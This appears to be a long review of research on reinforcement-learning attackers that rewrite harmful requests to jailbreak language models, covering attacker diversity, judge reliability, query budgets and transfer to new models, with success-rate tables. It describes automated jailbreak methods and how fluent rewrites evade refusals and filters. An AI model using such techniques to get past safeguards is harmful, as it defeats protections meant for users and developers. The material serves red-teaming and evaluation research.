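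The other filter rejects attacks that do not resemble a plausible conversation with a user. This rules out strange texts that exploit a quirk of the defender or the judge, and favours the fluent, ordinary language that makes rewriting attacks hard to screen out.

These filters would be useful for training any rewriter, but GPT-Red is weak evidence about rewriting. Wallace and colleagues say it was trained less on refusals than on prompt injection, and their main results are about prompt injection.

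### Why attackers settle on a few strategies

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to become repetitive, as Perez and colleagues' attackers did in 2022. By the end of AdvGRPO's training, the attacker presented nearly every request as material for the same kind of fiction and varied only the details. Researchers call this mode collapse, and it is mainly a problem for developers, who need to find more than one weakness.

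Tava measured the loss in the three runs mentioned above, which trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender together. After 24 updates, the average difference in meaning between attacks on the same request had fallen by 37% to 39%, and the share of requests on which the first attempt succeeded had risen from almost nothing to between 58% and 85%. The attacks also grew longer, which explains part of the fall. Among attacks of similar length, the fall was about 30%.

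An attacker can lose variety even when the defender isn't learning to block its strategies. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one attacker against a defender that was also learning and another against a defender that never changed. After 12 updates, the attacker facing the unchanging defender had lost 50% of its variety, compared with 11% for the other attacker. After 24 updates, the losses were similar, at 48% and 45%. A learning defender therefore seems to delay the loss of variety without preventing it. The length of the delay is uncertain because Tava ran each version only once, and the two runs had already diverged before the first defender update.

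The advantage formula suggests a better explanation. Late in the run with a learning defender, more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time, and the others 52%. GRPO compares each attack with its group's average, which by then was about 60%, and the standard deviation of successes and failures at that rate is 0.49. The average advantage of the less common attacks is therefore roughly (0.52 − 0.60) / 0.49 = −0.16, so training keeps making them rarer even though they work about half the time. Tava recorded averages between −0.12 and −0.18 for such attacks at around the same stage.

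Tava's evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the experiments did not change the reward. The small difference in success that starts the process could come from the defender, the judge or the attacks themselves.

### Attempts to keep attacks varied

AdvGRPO first tried two methods to make the attacker's word choice less predictable. The usual measure of this is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. One method gave the attacker a bonus for higher entropy in its first five tokens, where it usually commits to a strategy. The other rebalanced the updates to keep entropy steady. AdvGRPO then sampled eight attacks per request from each attacker.

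| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Rebalanced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Difference in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the attacks slightly more varied but lowered their success rate by ten percentage points, and a slightly larger bonus made the attacker incoherent. Rebalancing changed little. When the researchers read the attacks, they found that neither remedy had produced new strategies. The bonus had mostly led the attacker to put the same idea in different professional or fictional settings. A strategy can be worded in thousands of ways, so an attacker can raise its entropy considerably without changing its strategy.

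*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) reports the same problem in prompt injection. It studied two attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, whose designers used entropy bonuses or rewards for differences between texts to try to keep the attacks varied. Both attackers could earn these rewards by rephrasing a familiar attack. During training, PISmith succeeded 69% of the time and RL-Hammer 33%. Yet 47.5% of a new set of attacks succeeded against a model trained to resist PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% against a model trained on RL-Hammer's. An attacker's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well training on its attacks protects a model.

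In preliminary self-play against a single defender, GPT-Red's attackers often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders instead. When the defenders resist different things, no single strategy beats them all, and the attacker gains by finding each one's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. This shows that the attacks varied between defenders, but an attacker could still use only one strategy against each.

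The remedy may also depend on GPT-Red's ability to query a defender before committing to an attack. A rewriter that sends a single message without knowing which model will read it cannot tailor the attack to that model. Training it against a population of defenders would favour whichever strategy works on most of them, which could narrow its attacks instead. The AdvGRPO paper suggests a pool of defenders as future work but does not try one.

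Another approach is to reward the attacker for using different strategies. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks that unfold over several messages. During training, a judge labels the strategies in each attack, and those that are rare in the group of attacks earn extra reward. Attacks that differ in content earn a second bonus, which is calculated after removing the part of the measurement that reflects the request's topic. Only attacks that work well enough can earn either bonus.

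In a test on 30 requests, removing that last condition raised the variety score from 0.26 to 0.32 but cut first-attempt success from 67% to 41%, because the attacker could now earn rewards for original attempts that failed. Roughly doubling the bonuses from the chosen setting also cut the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded within five attempts, from 93% to 73%.

The full version succeeded on 98.8% of AdvBench requests within ten attempts against its training target, a small Llama model. The strongest earlier attacker, SEMA, reached 97.1%, but its attacks were less than half as varied. Padmakumar and colleagues had less success with a simpler bonus that rewarded attacks for differing from an untrained model's. It improved variety in some runs, but in others training collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

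## How is success scored when only the target's answers can be seen?

A tester with black-box access has only the original request, the rewrite and the target's answer to work with. An attack has worked if the answer fulfills the original request. Huang and colleagues score R2J with three indirect measures of this, each of which leaves something out.

### R2J's three measures

The first two are the harmfulness and similarity scores that GPT-3.5 also gives during training. A refusal gets 1 for harmfulness, and an answer that fully carries out a forbidden instruction gets 5. The judge's instructions include the usage policy of the company that made the target, so the same answer could get different scores for a Meta model and an OpenAI model.

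A rewrite needs a similarity mark of at least 3, which the instructions define as "some shared elements, suggesting related tasks". If it scores lower, the attempt counts as a failure and its harmfulness mark becomes 1. Huang and colleagues apply this rule only to R2J, PAIR and TAP, the attacks in which a language model writes the prompts.

The third measure, which they report as the ASR, needs no model. A program searches the answer for 49 phrases typical of refusals and counts a success if it finds none. The list contains apologies, but also "illegal", "legally" and "creativity". The program would therefore count an answer with full instructions as a refusal if it added that they are illegal, and would count a page of nonsense as a success. Researchers still use such lists because they take little compute. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of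 models* (2026) scores about 215,000 answers, mainly with a list of 30 phrases, and uses a language model as a second judge.

To check GPT-3.5's marks, Huang and colleagues asked five people to mark 50 randomly chosen samples and took the most common mark for each. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.773 for harmfulness and 0.698 for similarity. Kappa rose to 0.913 for harmfulness and 0.801 for similarity when marks were compared only on whether they were at least 3.

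The agreement is good, but 50 samples are too few to measure a low error rate. If half of them were failed attacks and the judge marked all 25 correctly, its false positive rate (the share of failures it counts as successes) could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. GPT-3.5 also marked a set of 2,500 samples ten times, and its average marks barely changed. This suggests that random noise has little effect on the averages, but the judge could still be making the same mistakes each time.

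### Was R2J 20 points ahead?

The table compares R2J with the strongest other attacks on the 520 AdvBench requests. ArtPrompt hides words in pictures made of keyboard characters. AutoDAN uses the target's weights to search for text to add to the request. AmpleGCG-Plus is a model that writes nonsense suffixes.

| Attack | GPT-3.5: ASR | GPT-3.5: harmfulness | Llama 2: ASR | Llama 2: harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
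| None | 0.38% | 1.01 | 0.38% | 1.01 |
| TAP | 52.31% | 2.96 | 26.94% | 1.74 |
| PAIR | 62.50% | 3.49 | 25.38% | 1.80 |
| ArtPrompt | 87.12% | 3.69 | 43.46% | 1.82 |
| AutoDAN | – | – | 52.69% | 3.06 |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | 6.92% | 1.35 | 31.92% | 3.72 |
| R2J | 86.54% | 4.20 | 75.38% | 3.79 |

Huang and colleagues claim an improvement of over 20% on both targets, but this is true only for Llama 2, where R2J's attack success rate is 22.7 percentage points above AutoDAN's. On GPT-3.5, ArtPrompt succeeded on three more requests than R2J, although R2J beat PAIR by 24 points and its average harmfulness was 14% higher than ArtPrompt's.

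AdvBench was also R2J's training set. The training loop makes about 60 rewrites of every request and keeps the best, whereas a fixed template gives each request one wording. These results therefore show how R2J performs on requests it has already rewritten many times. The same is true of its results on three other collections, because each attacker was tested on the collection it had trained on. The ASR there was 88% to 98% against GPT-3.5 and 83% to 93% against Llama 2.

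AdvBench is also repetitive. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520 requests. An attacker that finds one good wording for that subject could raise its success rate by almost five percentage points.

The ASR and the harmfulness marks sometimes disagree so much that they can't both be right. AmpleGCG-Plus has an ASR of only 31.92% on Llama 2, but its average harmfulness is almost as high as R2J's. Even if every answer that passed the phrase test scored 5, the answers that failed it must have averaged

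(3.72 − 0.3192 × 5) / 0.6808 = 3.1

if both measures cover the same answers. So the phrase test rejected many answers that GPT-3.5 considered harmful. With ArtPrompt on Llama 2, the problem is the reverse. Even if every answer that failed the phrase test scored only 1, those that passed averaged no more than 2.9, so many of its "successes" contained little harm. By harmfulness, R2J's lead on Llama 2 is 0.07 of a mark.

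### When the answer fits the rewrite but not the request

Neither of GPT-3.5's marks compares the answer with the original request, because the harmfulness judge sees only the rewrite. (The paper's description of the harmfulness prompt mentions "the original instructions", but its notation shows that the program inserts the rewrite.)

Intent drift can therefore affect the results. In the "child process" example, suppose the attacker turns "How do I kill a child process?" into "How do operating systems end programs that other programs have started?" The target replies with a general explanation but no command.

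| Comparison | Mark out of 5 | Does R2J make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original request and rewrite | 3 | Yes |
| Rewrite and answer | 5 | Yes |
| Original request and answer | 1 | No |

The attempt passes, although the user still cannot end the process. A higher pass mark for similarity would catch this case but would also fail more attempts that succeeded. For example, a request for a list of basic Linux commands is not very similar to the original, yet the answer might well include the right command.

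Souly and colleagues avoid both errors by leaving the rewrite out. Their judge, StrongREJECT, receives only the original request and the answer. It decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer with no specific information that would help with the original request counts as a refusal, so the general explanation above would score 0. An answer with the right command, rated 5 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, would score (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875.

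To compare judges with people, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 answers, which four models gave to 60 requests under 17 jailbreaks. In the table, bias is the judge's average score minus the human average, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely the judge's ranking of the 17 jailbreaks matched the human ranking, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order.

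| Judge | Bias | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a five-point harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.152 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.85 |

The phrase search overrated the average answer by almost half the scale and tended to rank the worse jailbreaks higher. Some of these jailbreaks garble or translate the request, and the target often gives a useless reply. Fluent rewrites might lead to fewer useless replies, so the error could be smaller for them.

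In a more recent test, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 AdvBench requests. One was Takemoto's rewriting attack, in which the target itself rephrases the question. Their judges included a phrase search and the model Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions. The table averages the success rates over the three models.

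| Attack | Phrase search | StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarer languages | 96.0% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 22.7% |
| Persuasive arguments | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| None | 12.7% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under the phrase search but last under the stricter judge. Nguyen and colleagues read one model's 50 final answers to the translated requests, and 31 only translated the request back into English. Rewriting's success rate fell from 88.0% under the phrase search to 22.7% under the stricter judge, and from 66% to zero on Llama 2.

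R2J's ASR comes from the same kind of phrase search, so it probably overstates how often the answers are useful. The overestimate should be smaller than for Takemoto's attack, because R2J also selects for harmful answers, while Takemoto's attack is designed only to avoid a refusal. Nobody has published a rescoring of R2J's answers against the original requests, and Nguyen and colleagues did not check their stricter judge against human ratings.

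Several newer methods do compare the answer with the original request. *SEMA* (2026) makes this comparison part of the attacker's reward. Its judge's example gives an alignment score of 1 to an answer that explains only the consequences of an act when the request was for instructions, compared with 9 for a nearly perfect match. *DARWIN* (2026) checks separately whether the disguised prompt keeps the original goal and whether the answer fulfils it. Checking the answer is enough to catch a false success, but checking the prompt as well helps explain a failure. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) prepares a reference for each original request, with keywords and points that a complete answer should cover.

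An answer can address the right request and still be wrong. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) requires a successful answer to be relevant to the original intent, factually correct and sufficiently complete, with any steps in a workable order. This is a sensible standard for estimating how much a model would help an attacker. A developer checking whether a model follows its refusal policy would also want to count wrong answers, since the model should have refused. The two success rates measure different things, so a paper that reports one should not compare it with the other.

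### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Even with a clear definition of success, the judge will sometimes be wrong. If a is its false positive rate and b is its false negative rate, the share of real successes that it misses, then on average

observed ASR = (1 − b) × true ASR + a × (1 − true ASR)

Suppose a is 10%, b is 5% and the true ASR is 40%. The observed ASR is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 44%, which is close to the true rate. But with the same judge, an attack that never works would have an observed ASR of 10%.

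Comparisons between attacks can go wrong when the judge's error rates differ between them. For example, one attack might have a true ASR of 40% and another 30%, with a judge that misses 5% of successes from both. If the judge's false positive rate is 5% for the better attack and 25% for the worse one, the measured ASRs are 41% and 46%, which reverses the order. This could happen if the worse attack produces more answers that sound harmful but are useless.

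A judge that is equally accurate on two target models can still make their attack success rates (ASRs) look different when they are the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which both models have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge makes more false negatives on one model, which gives a measured ASR of 46%, and more false positives on the other, which gives 60%.

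Real judges can differ by much more than this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. The judges were the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose models given a short instruction. Precision is the share of the judge's "successes" that people also labelled as successes, and recall is the share of human-labelled successes that the judge also marked as successes. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the ASR that would result from using each judge on the same answers.

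| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The general-purpose models missed many harmful answers. Gao did not tune the instructions given to these models, so better wording might have helped. Larger models would probably also do better.

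To correct for false positives, Gao suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 53% × 0.835 = 44%, close to the human figure. But precision depends on how common real successes are, so the correction fails when an attack is much weaker than those in the validation set. The classifier's false positive rate here is about 16%. If an attack's true ASR were 5%, the classifier would report about 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would give 17%. It is safer to rearrange the earlier formula:

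true ASR = (observed ASR − a) / (1 − a − b)

This recovers the 5%, provided that a and b are the same for the new attack as for the validation set.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found that four specialised judges did little better than guessing at whether an answer was harmful. The study collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models, obtained with direct requests and four kinds of attack, and tested the judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The HarmBench classifier, which was 90% accurate in Gao's test, was right about only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

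Much of the difference comes from which answers were judged. Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only answers that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. By their counts, people considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) harmful. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but its statement that there were fewer answers at each higher level of harm fits the counts.) The labellers were not strict, as they accepted partial compliance and did not require the information to be correct.

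These results are a warning about searches that use a judge to select answers, because such searches produce this kind of filtered set. They don't show that judges are useless on an ordinary mixture of answers. R2J is one of the searches affected, since GPT-3.5 picks the best attempts and then provides the harmfulness scores in the results. The phrase search has other faults, but it is independent of that selection.

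Using several judges is only a partial remedy. Schwinn and colleagues found that their judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests whose answers were easiest to judge raised accuracy, but only to 70%.

The design of the judge also matters. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled answers. Five need a general-purpose model, and Mu gave all five the same one so that any differences would come from their methods. JADES performed best. It splits the original request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. For the child process question, the sub-questions might be how to find the process's number and which command ends it.

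On the first set of 400 answers, JADES agreed with people 92.3% of the time and had a false positive rate of 5.8%. StrongREJECT agreed 89.5% of the time, and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. On the second set, which had 330 answers and no outright refusals, JADES agreed 95.2% of the time, with a false positive rate of 3.9%, and StrongREJECT agreed 93.0% of the time. The team that built JADES also made the first set, which might have favoured JADES, but a rival evaluator's developers made the second.

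A judge can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong about many of the answers it counts as successes. JailbreakBench's evaluator, which gives a single overall verdict, classified 85.5% of the second set correctly, but people agreed with only 64.7% of its "successes". Only 73 of the 330 answers were real successes, so a judge that labelled every answer a failure would have been right 78% of the time.

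### More attempts bring more successes, real and false

Since one successful attempt per request is enough, even a rare false positive has many chances to count. When R2J attacks a new model, it makes up to 30 attempts per request and stops when GPT-3.5 gives an answer the full 5 marks for harmfulness. Suppose that all 30 attempts really fail, the judge has a 2% false positive rate, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false success is

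1 − 0.98^30 = 45%

If the attack works on 40% of requests, and the judge catches all of those successes but also counts 45% of the failures as successes, the reported ASR is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 67%. At the 3.9% false positive rate that Mu measured for the best evaluator, the chance of at least one false success in 30 attempts would be 70%.

These figures are only illustrative, because real mistakes are not independent. A judge that correctly classifies one refusal will probably do the same for 29 similar ones, which lowers the chance of a false success. A search guided by the judge's scores can raise that chance by moving towards answers that the judge scores too highly.

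The Best-of-N attack, for example, sends the target many versions of a request with random character changes, up to 10,000 in tests by Schwinn and colleagues. On one small Gemma model, it had the highest reported attack success rate of the attacks they compared, but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision for that attack. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

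More attempts also produce more real successes. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success after K attempts is 1 − 0.99^K, which is 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published comparison gave one method that many answers per request and another a single final answer. The comparison reported success rates of 89% and 31%, and its paper concluded that the first method was more effective. The figures could not support that conclusion because the two methods had such different numbers of answers.

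A fair baseline sends the unchanged request as many times as the attack sends its rewrites. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unchanged requests to Llama 2, 50 times each, and obtained an ASR of 83%. They raised the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to 2.0, far above normal settings. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the study that published these requests had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Many of the requests, such as one about how adult websites charge for subscriptions, were not clearly harmful.

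Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 unchanged AdvBench requests, asking Llama 2 each one 100 times at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. The ASR was 100% by phrase search, 50% by the judge with StrongREJECT's instructions, and about 42% by an informal reading of the answers. This suggests that Llama 2 sometimes answers harmful requests if asked often enough, even without rewriting.

R2J's 0.38% success rate for unchanged requests appears to come from trying each request once. Its targets ran at a temperature of 0.7, so their answers would have varied, and repeating the requests might have raised the rate considerably. Without that test, it is unclear how much of R2J's success comes from better wording and how much from repeated attempts. Takemoto's control with unchanged questions shows that repeated attempts can matter a lot.

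Changing the number of attempts each attack gets can reverse their ranking. On the model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first gave the rewriting attack up to 25 attempts per request and a science-fiction template only one. Rewriting had a success rate of 64%, against 32% for the template. When both had up to five attempts, the template reached 66% and rewriting 16%. This second comparison also cut rewriting's separate starting points from five to one, so having fewer attempts may not explain all of its drop.

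An attack's other settings also affect its ASR. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests with three instructions for the attacker model, each tried with one, two and three rounds of revision. Against Mistral 7B, the ASR of these nine versions ranged from 17% to 69% and averaged 39.7%. Across the three instructions, the average ASR was 20% with one round and 59% with three.

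Different versions also succeeded on different requests, and at least one succeeded on 88% of the requests. Maple and colleagues want researchers to publish this combined figure and the average alongside the best result. The combined figure is useful to a defender, who has to worry about every version, but it is not comparable to the ASR of a single version because it allows more attempts and retains every false positive from all nine versions. The judge was the HarmBench classifier, which had a false positive rate of about 16% on Gao's data.

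Reporting both the average and the highest score for each prompt helps to separate reliability from luck. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) sample ten answers to every prompt and score each against the original request. They report the average as the prompt's strength and use the highest score to decide whether the prompt succeeded. A prompt that gets one perfect answer and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a highest score of 1, while a prompt that gets a perfect answer every time scores 1 on both.

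### What a comparable score has to state

Researchers who report a success rate should define success and describe the requests, including whether the attacker trained on them. Chouldechova and colleagues also ask researchers to check that answering each request would break the relevant policy, and to report the judge's error rates separately for each target and attack. Researchers should also report the judge's version and instructions, and any role it had in training the attacker or choosing its answers.

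Researchers who report a query budget have to include the stopping rule and the number of separate searches. For a trained attacker, they should report the queries used in training next to those used in each later attack, because an attacker that needs ten queries per request may have used 31,000 during training. The target's version, system prompt and temperature can also change the result. Nguyen and colleagues recommend showing how success grows with the number of attempts and giving the unchanged requests the same query budget.

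For a test on harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, the core of such a report could be quite short. With invented figures, it might read as follows:

The attacker obtained a useful answer to 62 of 100 requests it had not been trained on, with ten attempts at each. Sending the unchanged requests ten times each produced useful answers to 20. We always made all ten attempts, at a temperature of 0.7. Two people compared 300 of the answers with the original requests. The judge had accepted 1% of the answers they rejected and rejected 7% of those they accepted.

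A reader could use the 1% rate to estimate how many of the 62 successes might be false. With ten independent attempts per request, up to 10% of the requests on which the attack really failed could be scored as successes. If the testers also keep every answer, other researchers can apply a different judge later without querying the target again.

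## Does a trained attacker work on models and requests it was not trained on?

Huang and colleagues claim that R2J's rewriting skill carries over to models and requests the attacker was not trained on. Most jailbreak papers use "transfer" more narrowly. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), for example, it means that a prompt optimised for one model also draws harmful answers from another. This is prompt transfer, in which the text of the prompt stays the same. In attacker transfer, an attacker trained against one model succeeds on another without retraining, often by writing new prompts and trying several of them.

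Suppose a rewriter trained against one model has learned to ask "How do I stop a subprocess that my program launched?" instead of how to kill a child process. Sending that sentence unchanged to a second model tests whether the prompt transfers. If the second model refuses it but answers another wording that the rewriter tries, the attacker has transferred even though the original prompt did not.

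Prompts that succeed on one model can often succeed on another. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took prompts that had worked on the open model Qwen3 8B and sent them unchanged to two commercial models. They succeeded 64.0% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompts from PAIR, transferred the same way, succeeded 18.7% and 27.3% of the time. All of these rates may be inflated because the test reused prompts that had already succeeded once, but the attacker also received no feedback from the new models.

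When R2J attacks a new model, its weights stay fixed, but it still gets feedback on its attempts. It first rewrites the original request and sends the result to the target. In each later round, it rewords its highest-scoring attempt so far and sends the new version. It stops when an answer gets the maximum score for harmfulness or after 30 queries. A high success rate on a new model could therefore come from what the attacker learned in training, from this search, or from both.

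### R2J against nine target models

Huang and colleagues tested two attackers this way, one trained against GPT-3.5 Turbo (version 0125, from January 2024) and one against the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Both were trained and tested on AdvBench. Six of the nine targets were commercial models and three had open weights. (The paper's text swaps these two numbers.) The table gives success rates measured by the phrase search, with average queries per request in brackets.

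| Target | Unchanged request | Attacker trained on GPT-3.5 | Attacker trained on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.38% | 61.35% (22.1) | 68.27% (18.1) |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.69% | 72.69% (20.0) | 71.73% (17.1) |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.85% | 79.23% (19.1) | 75.00% (18.9) |
| Gemini Pro | 5.58% | 83.08% (20.2) | 78.46% (19.1) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 9.23% | 83.46% (17.0) | 79.23% (20.9) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0125 | 0.38% | 78.27% (14.9) | 68.65% (18.3) |
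| GPT-4 0125 | 0.58% | 85.00% (15.9) | 73.85% (17.2) |
| GPT-4o | 7.12% | 85.19% (11.4) | 84.62% (12.5) |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.27% | 89.62% (11.5) | 84.81% (13.3) |

The attacker trained on GPT-3.5 averaged 79.77% over the nine targets, and the one trained on Llama 2 averaged 76.06%. Each average includes the model the attacker was trained on. Without it, the averages rise slightly, to about 80.0% and 77.0%.

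The attackers did better on average on unfamiliar models than on the one each had trained on, because the two training targets were among the three hardest models for either attacker. The averages therefore mix the effect of an unfamiliar target with the effect of an easier one.

A fairer comparison keeps the target fixed and changes the attacker. On Llama 2 7B, the attacker trained against that model succeeded on 68.27% of requests, and the one trained against a different model succeeded on 61.35%, a gap of 7 percentage points. On GPT-3.5 Turbo 0125, the gap was 10 points. Training against a different model therefore lowered the success rate, but most of it remained. The true loss could be larger than these gaps, because 30 scored attempts give an ill-suited attacker a chance to find a rewrite that works.

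Huang and colleagues describe the loss from transfer as "only about 8%". That figure matches the drop in success rate on the models the attackers were trained against, from 86.54% to 78.27% on GPT-3.5 and from 75.38% to 68.27% on Llama 2. The models and requests were the same as in training, but the finished attacker started afresh on each request with at most 30 attempts, whereas the training run had made about 60. The 8% therefore measures the effect of allowing fewer attempts and is little evidence of how well the attackers work on unfamiliar models.

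The right-hand column of the table matters most to a company that sells access to a model, because someone can train an attacker against Llama 2 on private hardware, where no provider sees the failed attempts, before using it on a commercial service. The attacker trained against Llama 2 averaged about 78% on the six commercial models.

Both attackers averaged about 17 queries per request, though Huang and colleagues say the attacks need "only a few queries". Over the 520 requests in AdvBench, that is roughly 9,000 queries to each new target, compared with some 31,000 during training. Attacks on hard targets used much of the budget of 30 attempts per request. The GPT-3.5-trained attacker's average harmfulness score on Llama 2 7B was 3.20, so at most 55% of the requests could have received the full score of 5. Unless the similarity rule lowered some of those scores afterwards, at least 45%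 of the requests must have gone through all 30 attempts.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the newest of the nine models, were the easiest to attack. Huang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more vulnerable to R2J, but the nine differ in many other ways, including how their developers trained them to refuse.

### New requests for a familiar target

To test whether attackers work on new requests, the researchers trained them on three other collections of harmful requests and then ran them on AdvBench, with the same search and the same limit of 30 queries. Each attacker targeted the model it had been trained against.

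| Training requests | Number | On GPT-3.5 | On Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench itself | 520 | 78.27% | 68.27% |
| CatQA | 550 | 73.27% | 63.85% |
| DangerousQA | 200 | 74.23% | 59.23% |
| HEx-PHI | 330 | 56.15% | 42.88% |

On GPT-3.5, the attackers trained on CatQA and DangerousQA came within 4 or 5 points of the one trained on the test requests. On Llama 2, the gaps were 4 and 9 points. With 520 requests, each rate has a sampling error of about 4 points either way, so most of these differences may be partly due to chance. Huang and colleagues also trained only one attacker for each combination, and repeating the training might have given different results.

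The gap for HEx-PHI was 22 points on GPT-3.5 and 25 on Llama 2, too large to be chance. The amount of training data doesn't explain it either, because DangerousQA is smaller. Training had also gone well, with R2J reaching 88.18% against GPT-3.5 and 82.73% against Llama 2 on HEx-PHI's own requests. Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to the kinds of harm in HEx-PHI, which differ from those in the other collections. If they are right, the attacker learned wordings that suit particular subjects at least as much as it learned a general way of rewording.

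PAIR, whose attacker has no special training, succeeded on 62.50% of AdvBench requests against GPT-3.5, compared with 56.15% for the R2J attacker trained on HEx-PHI. Against Llama 2, PAIR succeeded on only 25.38%, well below R2J even with its least suitable training set.

The good results for CatQA and DangerousQA are harder to interpret, because a new collection can still contain requests similar to those the attacker was trained on. Harmful-request collections cover many of the same subjects, and AdvBench repeats some requests many times. Huang and colleagues do not report checking the collections for near-duplicates. The tests also measured transfer only towards AdvBench, so they don't show how well an attacker trained on AdvBench would work on HEx-PHI.

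### The tests that R2J left out

Neither the cross-model test nor the cross-dataset test changed both the target model and the source of the requests. A real attacker may well face an unfamiliar model and an unfamiliar request together, and the two losses in effectiveness might add up or even compound. Huang and colleagues could have tested this without further training, because they already had eight attackers, one for each pairing of two targets and four request collections. For example, they could have run the attackers trained on DangerousQA against GPT-4o or Gemini with AdvBench requests.

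The other, more serious omission is that nobody gave an untrained rewriter the same 30 queries. If attempts were independent, a rewriter with only a 5.2% chance of success on each would succeed on 80% of requests within 30 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has refused four polite versions of a question will probably refuse the fifth, but a rather weak rewriter could still reach 80%.

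Two controls would show how much the training contributes. One is to replace the trained attacker with the ordinary Llama 3 8B and run the same search with the same instruction. The other is to send each request unchanged 30 times, a baseline that R2J's main results also lack.

The cross-dataset results offer one indirect clue. The four attackers in each column of the table used the same search, number of queries and target, and differed only in their training requests. On GPT-3.5, their success rates ranged from 56% to 78%, so training affects how well an attacker performs on AdvBench. The results don't show how an untrained rewriter would score. If it scored 50%, all four kinds of training helped, but if it scored 65%, training on HEx-PHI lowered the success rate and the other three kinds raised it by 8 to 13 points.

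### Changing the model and the requests together

*Learning to Attack and Defend* fills the first of these gaps by also testing the AdvGRPO attackers against three models not used in training: Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. The tests used the held-out AdvBench requests and HarmBench. The table covers the attackers that send a single message, and each cell gives the AdvBench figure first, then the HarmBench figure.

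| Target | 7B attacker | 9B attacker, with reasoning | 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (used in training) | 72.5% / 69.5% | 79.1% / 71.0% | 79.1% / 79.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 80.8% / 64.0% | 75.0% / 72.0% | 77.5% / 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% / 55.5% | 69.1% / 62.0% | 71.6% / 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.3% / 60.0% | 68.3% / 49.5% | 69.1% / 68.5% |

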